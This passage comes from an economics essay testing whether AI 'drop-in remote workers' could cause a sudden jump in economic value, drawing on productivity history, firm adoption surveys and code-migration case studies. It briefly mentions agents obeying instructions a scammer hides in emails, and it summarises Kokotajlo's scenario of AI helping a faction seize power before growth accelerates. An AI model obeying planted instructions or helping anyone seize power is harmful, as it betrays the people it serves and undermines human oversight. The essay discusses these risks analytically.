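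The case supports premise 2, but it isn't a precedent for the sonic boom. Aschenbrenner expects that surge because firms won't need to rebuild anything, whereas productivity surged in the 1920s because firms had finally rebuilt their factories.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, offer a general account of why productivity figures can disappoint for years after a major invention. It applies to general purpose technologies, such as steam power or computers, which have uses across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The sequence is as follows:

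1. A firm buys the new equipment, which its accountants record as investment.
2. It also moves staff from their usual work to redesigning processes, writing software and training colleagues. This creates something of lasting value, but no asset appears on the balance sheet. The firm pays the same wages and has less to sell, so measured productivity falls below its true level.
3. The new processes start to pay off. Statisticians see more output from the same recorded labour and equipment, and measured productivity overshoots.
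4. Eventually the hidden investment grows no faster than the stock of hidden assets, and the error in the growth figures disappears.

On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J. For a single type of equipment, the amount by which official figures understate productivity growth is

(m − 1) × s × (investment growth − capital growth)

where m is the total value of the assets created per dollar of recorded investment, and s is recorded investment as a share of output. Suppose that each dollar spent on AI goes with three dollars of unrecorded work, so that m is 4, and that recorded AI investment is 1% of output. If investment grows 30 percentage points faster than the existing stock, official figures understate productivity growth by 3 × 0.01 × 30, or 0.9 percentage points a year. If investment later grows 10 points slower than the stock, they overstate it by 0.3 points.

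In the version of their paper published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if the hidden assets connected with computer hardware and software were counted. In their 2018 version, they calculated that hidden investment in AI would have to be $2.70 to $4.10 for each recorded dollar to explain the whole slowdown in US growth. They considered this plausible because earlier research had found that a dollar spent on computers was associated with as much as $11.80 of stock market value. In a revised abstract, they describe the AI effect up to then as "small but growing".

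These estimates are only as reliable as the share prices they are based on. Investors may value a firm at more than its recorded assets because it has well-designed processes, but also because it has a monopoly or because they are too optimistic.

For premise 2, flat productivity figures show neither that a technology is useless nor that gains are coming. Firms may be building something that statisticians can't measure, but a firm that spends two years redesigning its processes around the wrong tool produces the same dip. David warned that such "blind alleys" could outweigh the gains for a time.

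### Hanson's forecast

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, predicts in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that AI will take decades to have a large effect. By that he means a noticeable change in GDP growth or in the share of people who work. He argues that AI is a general purpose technology (the "GPT" of the title), like steam, electricity and personal computers. Those all took decades to have a large effect because firms had to reorganise and build up whatever else the technology needed. He adds that one needn't follow the technical details to reach this forecast.

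Other technologies also spread slowly. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the microprocessor came out in 1971 and that manufacturers sold only 20 million personal computers in 1990. Electric lighting and home computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households.

Hanson quotes Andrew McAfee, who disagrees and expects generative AI to take effect faster because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes far more than that, and that many firms have found it hard. Both have a point. Electricity needed power stations and transmission lines before most factories could use it cheaply, whereas AI reaches any office that is already online. That removes a large part of the forty-year delay, but not the part caused by old factory layouts. The wholesaler's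 three customer databases are a fair equivalent of those layouts.

That makes "decades" a weak inference from a handful of cases. Even the comparison between motors and computers depends on the measure. On a broad one, David found that computers spread as far in 18 years as electric motors had in 25. On a narrower one, which he thought fairer, both spread at about 26% a year. Hanson is also willing to ignore the details, which weakens his argument if one of them is that the new machine can do some of the reorganising itself. His argument is much better evidence that integration takes years than that it takes decades.

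### A person with a chatbot and a firm with a new process

Individuals adopted chatbots very quickly, with almost no integration work. Even Hanson grants that millions of people pay roughly $10 a month for them. This seems at first to contradict premise 2.

But the clerk can use a chatbot without the wholesaler changing anything. If it saves her three minutes on each of 2,000 reminders a year, that comes to 100 hours, worth $4,000, at hardly any fixed cost. The ledger entries take as long as before, the sales team is no quicker to report disputes, and the firm employs the same number of clerks. The firm may not gain the $4,000 if she spends the saved time writing longer emails. To save the full 600 hours, it has to do the integration work.

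Personal computers followed this pattern. David describes how they spread through offices in the 1980s with general-purpose software for word processing, spreadsheets and presentations. People produced more documents, and the documents looked better, but offices organised their work much as before. Firms tended to start with whatever required the least reorganisation. He also thought that these packages made software built for particular tasks seem less necessary. Chatbots could have a similar effect at the wholesaler. Because the clerk already has one, integration would save only another $20,000 a year, and would take 18 months to pay for itself instead of 15.

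Premise 2 requires only that the kind of change firms make be slow, provided that most of the value depends on it. In the invented example, a sixth of the saving arrives without any integration. If the real share were five-sixths, firms would have only a small backlog of unrealized savings for drop-in remote workers to release. Staff with chatbots probably also capture some of the savings on the 40 small workflows that never justified a project.

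The share must vary a lot between jobs. A freelance translator is her own firm, so she can rearrange her whole business around a new tool in an afternoon. A programmer can get a lot from a coding assistant while the rest of the company works as before, though colleagues still have to review and release the code. Chasing invoices involves the ledger, the sales team and the customer, and Aschenbrenner's "tons of schlep" is most believable for work like this, which passes through many hands.

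## Whether an AI worker is easier to take on than a tool

Premise 3 is that a firm can take on a drop-in remote worker much as it takes on a new clerk, with far less integration work than a tool needs. The wholesaler has to set up a tool separately for each workflow, whereas most of the work of taking on a clerk comes at the start, and she then picks up the price lists and customs forms as they come in.

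In the invented figures, fitting tools into invoice chasing and all 40 small workflows would cost $350,000 and save $64,000 a year. Recovering the cost would take five and a half years, longer than the arrangements last. If colleagues instead spent 300 hours at $40 an hour showing an AI clerk how the office works, and it then handled all this work, onboarding would cost $12,000 and pay for itself in just over two months.

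That result is sensitive to the setup cost of each workflow. If every small workflow still needs $4,000 of data connections, permissions and testing before the AI can work on it, the firm has to spend another $160,000, and each small workflow only breaks even over its four years. Premise 3 therefore depends on how much of the cost comes from setting up the worker once and how much from setting up each workflow. Most objections to the premise are reasons to think that the workflow costs will persist.

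### The argument from hiring

Firms have long experience of taking on people. Someone opens the accounts, a manager explains the job, colleagues answer questions, and a probation period catches the worst mistakes. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggests that this matters for AI because firms, which until recently could hire only people, are full of "human-shaped holes" and have hardly any AI-shaped ones. A chatbot doesn't fit a human-shaped hole unless the firm rebuilds something around it, whereas an AI that could do everything a person does at a keyboard would fit at once. Gwern concludes that language models may be of little use for taking over someone's work until they can suddenly replace that person, which is close to the sonic boom argument on the scale of one job.

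Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, goes further, arguing that an AI with human abilities would be easier to take on than a human. It could read a company's entire Slack and shared drive in minutes and immediately absorb whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Patel also describes hiring as a "lemons market", in which employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad and a bad hire is expensive. A firm that was happy with one AI clerk could avoid this problem by starting another copy.

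Patel quotes a thought experiment by Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AI. Byrnes says that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants enter the economy immediately, and that artificial general intelligence will be able to do whatever makes this possible. He offers the comparison as a reply to people who say that new technologies take a long time to enter the economy.

The thought experiment compares AI with a capable person who has just arrived, instead of with the electric motor, and so suggests that adoption would take weeks instead of decades. An engineer who moves from Lagos to Toronto finds out who needs an engineer, learns the local software and asks for help when she gets stuck, without waiting for the economy to reorganise around her.

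But she fits in quickly partly because of her ability and partly because Toronto already has arrangements for people. She can sign a contract and open a bank account, and her employer can call her references or dismiss her. Skill doesn't help much where those arrangements are missing, as when a foreign-trained doctor waits years for a licence. An AI with human abilities would by definition have her skills, but not her legal and social standing. Byrnes's example is still a good answer to anyone who infers from steam and electricity that *everything* new must spread slowly.

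Patel agrees with Aschenbrenner on premise 3, but uses it to argue that slow diffusion doesn't explain why firms get so little from AI outside coding. He calls that explanation "cope". Companies hire people all the time, he argues, so they would be hiring the models too if the models were as capable as people. On his view, the backlog that Aschenbrenner's argument needs doesn't exist, because the models aren't capable enough yet.

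Vetting a copy also guarantees less than it sounds. The firm has tested it on only one job, with one set of records, and the developer may replace the model within a year. Ten copies of one model will also probably misread a contract in the same way, which ten human clerks rarely do. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and their coauthors have proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Two AI clerks with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of checking. Suppose each gets 97 out of 100 reminders right. If one makes all its mistakes on credit notes, a manager can handle those herself, but if the other makes mistakes at random, she has to read all 100.

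### Learning on the job

Patel doubts that drop-in workers are close mainly because current models don't learn a job by doing it. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses the point, because the model would need separate training for the way this laboratory prepares its slides and for each small task after that, and few of these rounds of training would be worth the trouble. A human assistant, by contrast, learns from a sentence of correction or from her own mistakes. The problem is in effect the same as with the wholesaler's 40 small workflows, except that each task requires training a model instead of connecting software.

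Patel also cites AI developers' spending as evidence. They pay companies to build practice environments in which models rehearse using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things at work. One reply is that it is cheaper to teach Excel once than to have every customer teach it again. Patel grants this for common tools, but says people underrate how much of a job is specific to the company. He is probably right about that, but the developers' spending is weak evidence for it, since accountants also go to college before they start work, even though they can learn on the job.

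An AI worker can read all of a company's documents in minutes, but that doesn't teach it what nobody wrote down. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes their observation that much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit. At the wholesaler, for example, everyone in sales knows that one buyer ignores email but always answers the phone, though no document mentions it.

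A new human clerk doesn't know this either. She finds out by asking or by trial and error. An agent that keeps notes can do the same, and every other copy in the firm can then read them. This works well for facts but less well for skills like the biologist's, because she probably couldn't write down how she tells the cells apart. Patel predicted that in 2026 developers would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He also expects the improvement to come in stages, so he doesn't expect one laboratory to solve the problem all at once and pull ahead of the rest.

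Gwern suggests checking whether AI is really the obstacle by asking if you could give the task to a human who worked for free, had no memory of you and could communicate only by email. If not, a smarter model won't help. Gwern's own writing failed the test. When OpenAI's o1-preview was among the best models, Gwern could find uses for only about $50 of AI a month, but would have paid around $1,000 a month for a system that turned one-sentence ideas into finished short essays. Gwern thought the models of the time could probably have written such essays, given access to all the notes and past essays and a completely different way of working.

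The test provides evidence both for and against premise 3. It shows that taking on a remote human requires some effort. Some companies that supply remote assistants make new clients fill in forms and take a short course on how to use an assistant. But a firm that already employs someone to do a whole job through a screen has worked out how to delegate that job. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible for those existing jobs than for work that nobody has delegated before.

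### Accounts, contracts and blame

Office systems are designed for human users. They send login codes to a phone, are licensed by the named user and record who approved a payment. This is mostly a nuisance for a company taking on an AI clerk, because its IT department can set up the clerk much as it sets up a contractor, and needs to work out the procedure only once.

Deciding what the AI may do is harder. The firm lets its human clerk read the whole mailbox because it trusts her not to forward the customer list when an email tells her to. An agent may follow instructions that a scammer hides in an email, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them. A cautious firm will therefore grant permissions one task at a time and test each one, which brings back the cost per workflow. TechTarget's *As AI gets faster, the enterprise bottleneck moves* (2026) lists identity, data,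 workflows and testing among the places where problems appear as models improve.

The economist Kevin Bryan directly contradicts premise 3. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, argues that agents need *more* organisational change than chatbots do. A worker can try out a chatbot alone, perhaps ignoring a stern message from IT. Getting the most out of an agent means changing things that are hard to change, such as reporting lines, long-standing supplier relationships and the law. He ranks the challenges from easiest to hardest:

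1. Explain to the agent what the firm wants.
2. Make sure that it tries to do this.
3. Work out whether it can still succeed once other people and other agents respond to it.
4. Get it the information and help it needs from people and other AIs.
5. Persuade partners, customers and regulators to let it act.

Bryan regards the first two as technical and assumes for the sake of argument that developers solve them, which leaves the other three. If two companies' agents negotiate a 20,000-page contract, who signs it, and should that person be liable for terms that no human could read in full? How does a supplier know that an agent represents the firm it claims to?

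These questions concern new ways of running a business, such as Bryan's examples of agents that might bargain with suppliers, speed up research and monitor performance in real time. An AI clerk that sends the same reminders as its predecessor raises few of these problems, because customers already get automated emails about late payment and firms generally answer for their staff's mistakes. So Bryan and Aschenbrenner could both be right. A firm could gain quickly by putting an AI into an existing post, then wait years for the larger gains from reorganising, as factories did with the electric motor. The size of any early jump would then depend on how much value comes from doing existing jobs more cheaply.

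### Colleagues with something to lose

Gwern thought most of the examples in Constantin's account of data integration had little to do with AI. If an employee's career depends on nobody reading certain records, it doesn't matter whether a data scientist or an AI wants to read them. Bryan similarly expects that workers may hide how much a new method helps, as machinists on piece rates once did, and that anyone whose prospects depend on an agent's decisions will try to influence the agent.

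An AI clerk could easily get less help from colleagues than a human one. They help a human recruit partly because she will return the favour and because she has come to fill a gap. When an AI clerk asks the sales team how they settle disputes, they may suspect that their jobs are next and be less willing to explain. A chatbot that drafts emails causes much less alarm, so in this respect it is easier to take on than an AI worker.

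Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports a version of this from executives at companies that had adopted AI aggressively. In almost every company, a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier. They were finishing projects that had kept dozens of people busy for months, and intruding on the work of the legal, marketing and sales departments. This led to infighting, and there was no general boom. Mollick blames the design of the products, which he calls "single-player" because one person works with one AI or directs many agents. A company of 10,000 therefore ends up with 10,000 private accounts. The productivity figures are executives' impressions and presumably describe the best projects, but the infighting is what one would expect from Gwern's and Bryan's arguments.

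New companies can avoid the problem, since they have no departments to fight over. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses a piece in which Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argues that AI may speed up its own development without speeding up its adoption. The "Schumpeterian displacement" in the post's title is the alternative, in which new firms drive out those that are slow to adopt. How fast this could happen must depend on the industry. A start-up with AI bookkeepers can take clients from an accountancy practice within a year, but a start-up wholesaler still needs warehouses, credit and suppliers, even if AI makes it cheaper to chase invoices.

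Gwern expects that replacing old organisations will take decades in many cases. But Gwern also compares a technology held back by habit to water behind a levee, which a crisis can release abruptly. If so, resistance inside firms would delay the gains from AI workers but could also make them more sudden.

### Do organisations set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that organisations would keep the effects of AI gradual however capable the models became. *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four steps in their account:

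- Invention: researchers find new methods, such as a better way to train models.
- Innovation: companies turn the methods into products.
- Adoption: people and firms choose to use the products.
- Diffusion: organisations, laws and customs change to suit them.

A better model speeds up the early steps, but the later ones have their own speed limits, and the authors expect transformative effects to take decades. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the consequences of the delay are well known. They also note that OpenAI now sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, much as Palantir did, and take this as a sign that AI companies have reluctantly accepted that adoption is hard work.

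Like Patel, Narayanan and Kapoor have noticed that AI looks much better in tests than in company accounts. Patel concludes that the models can't do the work, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that organisations can't yet use them. If the wholesaler can hire a person as its clerk on Monday and have her chasing invoices by the end of the month, its messy records and office politics can't be what stops an equally able AI from doing the same. Any remaining obstacle must come from rules and attitudes that treat the AI differently from a person.

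Narayanan and Kapoor do expect such differences, and want some of them. They think people will keep supervising AI because poorly controlled systems make too many expensive mistakes. They also expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it has done it. This would reduce the gain from an AI clerk but wouldn't necessarily make the clerk hard to take on. If supervision used up a quarter of the wholesaler's $64,000, the onboarding would still pay for itself in three months.

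Safety is a better argument for slow adoption. The essay's example is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. No hospital should adopt an AI based only on a vendor's figures, but few offices face similar risks.

*Lab vs. Life* also gives the obvious reply, that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas firms had to adapt jobs to earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better models can remove barriers that lie outside the models. But they concede that their claims about those barriers will face a much harder test once agents become able enough to have large real-world effects, so the experience of 2026 is more informative than anything from the chatbot years.

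### What firms reported in 2026

Most of the figures come from companies that sell advice on adopting AI, and so have an interest in finding that clients need to reorganise. Genpact, a business services firm, surveyed 2,005 executives in 17 industries. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills) reports that 79% said their organisations had agents in production, but that on average only 49% of the AI projects funded in the previous two years had delivered the expected value. Deloitte found that 84% of organisations had not redesigned jobs or workflows around AI, and that fewer than 60% of workers with access to AI tools used them in their daily work.

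Taken at face value, the surveys support premise 2 more than they undermine premise 3, because few of the agents that firms report using could do an employee's whole job. Some, for example, check invoices against purchase orders.

One of Genpact's results suggests why an AI worker might be easier to take on than a tool. The obstacle executives named most often, at 46%, was difficulty putting saved time to use. If ten clerks each save four hours a week, they free up the hours of one full-time job, but the firm keeps paying ten salaries until somebody rearranges the work. An AI that fills a vacancy saves a salary from the first month.

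Vacancies come up slowly, however. If a fifth of the remaining human clerks leave each year and the firm gives only their posts to AI, AI will hold about half the posts after three years. A firm could move faster by dismissing people, but it would then need the cooperation of staff who expected to be dismissed next.

A firm could test premise 3 directly by filling some vacancies with people and others with agents, then counting the hours its staff spent getting each one started. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from the occupation where agents are already common.

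### Why agents reached programmers first

Software engineers were using agents for real work well before most other professions. Bryan wrote in October 2025 that programming was among the fields where the leading AI laboratories had concentrated their effort. One explanation is that the models were best at code. The other is that an AI can start work on a software project unusually easily, because most of what a newcomer needs to know is in the files and automated tests show within minutes whether a change has broken anything.

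The explanations lead to different expectations about everyone else:

| | Models were best at code | Files and tests made the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which jobs come next | Whichever jobs developers train models for | Jobs with good records and quick checks, such as reconciling accounts |
| A firm with messy records | Benefits about as early as its rivals | Waits until it has sorted them out |
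| Programming that tests don't cover | Goes nearly as well as the rest | Lags, although the skill is the same |
| A much better model | Opens up new jobs within months | Helps less until firms write more down |

They are hard to separate, because the same kind of test also helped developers train models on code. The most useful comparison is therefore within programming, between work that a computer can check and work that it can't.

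GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, provided the best-known case of the first sort. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how agents rewrote the program that manages the sessions, tools and AI model calls of GitHub's own coding assistant. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust, a faster programming language than the original TypeScript. The work took about three and a half months, and Toub estimates that before agents a whole team would have needed a year or two. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the AI cost around $120,000 and the project took roughly three weeks of Toub's time, or about a day a week.

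GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the changes and wrote the code that connects the new program to other products. The $120,000 leaves out their time. The rewrite was still very cheap. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a 2021 project at the software company Sentry, in which about ten engineers spent a year and a half converting 95,000 lines, at an assumed cost of $2 million to $4 million. That is more than $20 a line, compared with 15 cents for GitHub's AI bill. Even if GitHub's uncounted staff time had cost $1 million, its rewrite would have cost about $1.40 a line. The two projects used different languages and Sentry's may have been harder per line, but such differences are unlikely to explain so large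 a gap.

The agents could work with so little help because GitHub already had end-to-end tests, which check the whole program from the user's side. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, notes that these tests ran against the new code throughout. The team replaced the old program piece by piece in 128 sets of changes, and InfoQ reports that it kept releasing new versions while it did so. Each agent session had its own copy of the code, so nothing it tried could affect users until the team accepted the result. For one component, 15 sessions worked in parallel. No human read all 800,000 lines, as Jovanović points out, so the team must have relied heavily on the tests.

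GitHub had done much of the integration work years earlier for its human programmers. It had written down the context, automated the checking and given newcomers a safe place to make mistakes. The wholesaler has nothing like this. Its agent can't use a private copy of the mailbox to test whether a reminder will offend a customer.

Work with poorer checks has gone less smoothly, even with the same skills. Engineer's Codex says that a rewrite suits agents because the old program acts as a specification, but that they miss its hidden behaviour. New products are harder still, since no test can specify how a screen should feel to use. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a similar problem with the system through which customers' software reaches the company's models. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but customers relied on quirks that no test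 covered, so the company couldn't trust the new version until it had a way to check it. It compared the new version with the old system, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences.

These cases favour files and tests as the explanation, at least for how much work a firm can safely hand over. The agents' skill also mattered. Microsoft began trying out a coding agent on one of its most closely scrutinised projects in May 2025, though the project's files and tests had been much the same before agents were good enough to use them. Once a model is capable enough, the state of the firm's records and checks seems to decide how easily it can start.

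Premise 3 is therefore about right for existing computer-based jobs with good records and quick ways to spot a mistake, but too optimistic for most others. More jobs could join the first group, because agents can help build the missing checks, as they did at Anthropic. The wholesaler could have an AI clerk draft reminders for a month alongside the human clerk and compare the two sets before sending any of the AI's. This would test the whole job at once instead of one workflow at a time. It would show whether the AI does what the human clerk does, but not how customers would react to the AI's reminders where they differ.

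## What would count as a jump in economic value

Aschenbrenner didn't say how to measure the jump in economic value that he thought possible, or how large a rise would qualify. His supporters could therefore cite any very good year for AI companies, and skeptics could cite any ordinary year for the economy as a whole. Testing the claim requires defining a jump and choosing which quantity to measure.

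### Fast growth and a break in growth

If an AI company earned $1 billion one year, then $3 billion, $9 billion and $27 billion, the last figure would be predictable from the earlier tripling, even though it would look like an explosion on an ordinary graph. People who debate AI's abilities also distinguish fast progress from discontinuous progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI capable of producing 50% economic growth to arrive before AI capable of producing 100%. Such progress counts as continuous even if the gap between the two is short.

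AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of breaks in the history of technology, measures a break by how many years of earlier progress arrived at once. The calculation has four steps:

1. Decide whether the earlier figures follow a straight line or an exponential curve.
2. Work out the average rate of progress along it.
3. Calculate how many years at that rate would have produced the latest rise.
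4. Subtract the years that actually passed.

In AI Impacts' example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later it reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that rise of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new figure really departs from it.

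If something has grown g-fold every year and then grows m-fold in one year, that year contains log m / log g years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if revenue has tripled every year and then rises tenfold, the tenfold year contains log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, years of progress. One of those years was expected anyway, so revenue ends up about 1.1 years ahead of the earlier trend, which is not a large jump even though the growth is very fast.

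| Earlier growth per year | Growth in the latest year | Years of progress in that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold | Tenfold | 2.1 |
| Twofold | Tenfold | 3.3 |
| 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 24% | 11 |
| Threefold | 177,000-fold | 11 |

By this measure, an economy that grows by 5% after usually growing by 2% has departed further from its trend than the AI company with its tenfold year. The last row shows that AI Impacts' thresholds are too high for AI revenue. Even a moderate discontinuity within one year would take a company from $1 billion to $177 trillion, more than the whole world produces. A more usable threshold is three years of progress in one year. That means 27-fold growth for revenue that usually triples each year, eightfold growth for revenue that usually doubles, or about 6% growth for an economy that usually grows by 2%. The threshold is arbitrary, but it excludes most good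 years and a real jump could still meet it.

The choice of curve for the past trend can matter more than the threshold. Suppose revenue goes from $1 billion to $3 billion to $9 billion and then to $90 billion. A straight line through the first three figures rises by $4 billion a year, so the last year's growth equals about 20 years of progress. On an exponential curve, it equals 2.1 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the exponential curve in ambiguous cases, which is sensible for a young industry. It also requires at least two earlier figures, and generally treats repeated fast growth as a new trend from the third point onwards. If revenue rose tenfold every year from then on, the pace would have changed permanently, but the sonic boom argument requires only a single step, after which growth could slow again.

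Large breaks from trend are uncommon, but they do happen. AI Impacts found that 12 of the 38 technological trends it examined had at least one large and robust discontinuity. That share overstates how common discontinuities are, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain them. The best computer chess programs, by contrast, never got ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

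The number of discontinuities also depended heavily on what the researchers measured. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. Measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities, compared with 0.3 for measures of how well a product did its main job, though there were only six of those. Economic value is more like a measure of how well a product does its main job, which is a modest reason to expect it to rise more smoothly than scores on AI tests.

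### One clerk, four measures

Four quantities could jump when AI workers arrive: AI companies' revenue, their customers' savings, productivity, and gross domestic product (GDP). Productivity here means output per hour worked. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year, minus what firms buy from each other and use up, so that nothing is counted twice.

Suppose that the wholesaler has 20 staff, including a clerk who costs it $60,000 a year, and that an AI clerk takes over her job and does it exactly as well. The computing costs the developer $2,000 a year. Leaving onboarding aside, the result depends on who faces competition:

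| Change per year | One developer without rivals | Competing developers | Competing developers and wholesalers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI company revenue | +$50,000 | +$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| Wholesaler's profit | +$10,000 | +$58,000 | 0 |
| Savings to the shops it supplies | 0 | 0 | +$58,000 |
| Goods shipped per hour of staff time | +5% | +5% | +5% |
| GDP, while the old clerk has no job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

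The AI does the same work in every column, but its developer earns 25 times as much in the first as in the others. If several companies released drop-in remote workers at about the same time, competition could push the price down to cost, and revenue might not jump even though customers saved a lot of money. Conversely, a developer that outcompetes its rivals and then raises the price from $2,000 to $50,000 has increased its revenue 25-fold without adding any value.

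GDP doesn't change at first, because the wholesaler ships the same goods as before. The $60,000 that used to go to the clerk now goes to the developer, the wholesaler or the shops. GDP rises when the clerk starts producing something else, by roughly $60,000 if her next job pays as well as the last. Productivity can rise before then, because the firm ships the same goods with fewer hours of work. If many clerks stayed unemployed, productivity could jump while GDP barely moved.

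There is some early evidence for the third column. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found that greater use of AI was associated with lower prices for purchasers, partly because of lower labour and materials costs. This is a correlation, so AI may not have caused all of the difference in prices.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's GDP figures, treats AI bought by firms much as the table does. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The AI provider contributes $25 to GDP and the software company $75, for the same $100 total as if the company had written the code without AI and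 sold it at the same price. If the AI made the company's programmers faster, the gain should appear in its profits, but statisticians can't separate it from other sources of profit.

GDP can also rise before AI saves anyone an hour of work, because a new data centre counts as investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) attributes a larger share of US growth to AI when it counts the services that AI equipment produces as well as spending on the equipment. Only the services count towards a jump in economic value, since building data centres would raise GDP even if they then stood idle.

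### Value that nobody pays for

Customers' savings are the closest of the four to what Aschenbrenner meant by economic value, and the hardest to observe. For consumers, economists can estimate a product's value by asking people how much money they would accept to go without it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered each of about 2,000 American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated an average value of $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that is $172 billion a year, compared with about $14 billion that the main AI companies earned from consumers worldwide in 2025.

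Such a wide gap is not unusual. The same paper cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept only about 3% of the total benefit from major technologies in the later twentieth century. If the same is true of AI workers, revenue will be a poor measure of the size of a jump.

The $172 billion estimate is uncertain. Respondents didn't actually have to give up generative AI, and the average depends on a minority who value it highly, since half of users would have given it up for about $11. But 12% refused even $500, so the true average could be higher. In an updated series, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total rose from $116 billion in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026, although the average value per user fell slightly in the last four months. Three surveys in one year are too few to establish a trend, let alone a break in one. They also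 cover people using chatbots, and an office that uses an AI agent as a clerk could gain much more or much less.

Most of this value is missing from GDP. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, neither the GDP nor the productivity accounts consistently record services that firms provide below cost. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, write that official data poorly reflect changes in the quality of services and in how firms organise their work. If the AI clerk answers customers' queries in a minute instead of a day and the wholesaler keeps its prices the same, the statistics may not record the improvement.

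Correcting for quality gives a much higher growth rate than spending alone. The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey put US spending on AI computing at about $250 billion a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026). *Measuring the AI Economy* estimates that this spending grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. The second figure reflects better chips and more efficient algorithms as well as more spending. It helps track how much AI the economy produces, but a wholesaler with only 2,000 reminders to send wouldn't get 21 times the value from 21 times as much AI.

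### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

A different objection is that even perfectly measured GDP would miss the most important changes. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that what matters most is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this will probably come before growth in world output accelerates noticeably, to perhaps 9% a year or more.

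Kokotajlo's main reason is that power may be easier to gain than economic growth. To automate millions of jobs, an AI has to be cheaper than the people who do them, but a single AI that guided a political faction could be worth having even at a cost of $1 million a day. Growth is also slowed by the need to test new products and build factories, and by old companies defending their markets. Power can be gained faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo adds that European powers controlled the oceans and most of the Americas by 1700, long before world growth took off around 1850.

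He also describes his own version of a "sonic boom", more than three years before Aschenbrenner's essay. AI tools for research improve so fast in this scenario that by the time one generation has raised growth, developers have already built several better ones, at least one of which is dangerous. The backlog of newer tools resembles the backlog in Aschenbrenner's argument, but Kokotajlo concludes that economic figures would give little warning, while Aschenbrenner expects a jump in economic value.

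Christiano disagreed and, by Kokotajlo's account, expected output to speed up first, because companies can turn AI into products much faster than they could with earlier inventions. He thought they would therefore have months or years to use each version before a substantially better one replaced it. The historical comparison is also open to doubt, since Britain's population was already growing unusually fast well before 1700. But the researcher Matthew Barnett sided with Kokotajlo, pointing to a similar delay after the invention of the electric motor.

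Kokotajlo makes a good case that flat GDP doesn't prove AI is weak or safe, but he doesn't show that GDP is the wrong test for a jump in economic value. If an AI helped a faction seize power while offices carried on as before, that would matter far more than any change in the price of clerical work, but it wouldn't be a jump in economic value. Someone who predicts such a jump must expect people to eventually get more goods and services, or the same ones for less work. Output is the natural measure of that, allowing for the delay.

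### Tests for the conclusion

Aschenbrenner's conclusion can fail in several ways, and no single figure settles it. Five conditions follow from the argument:

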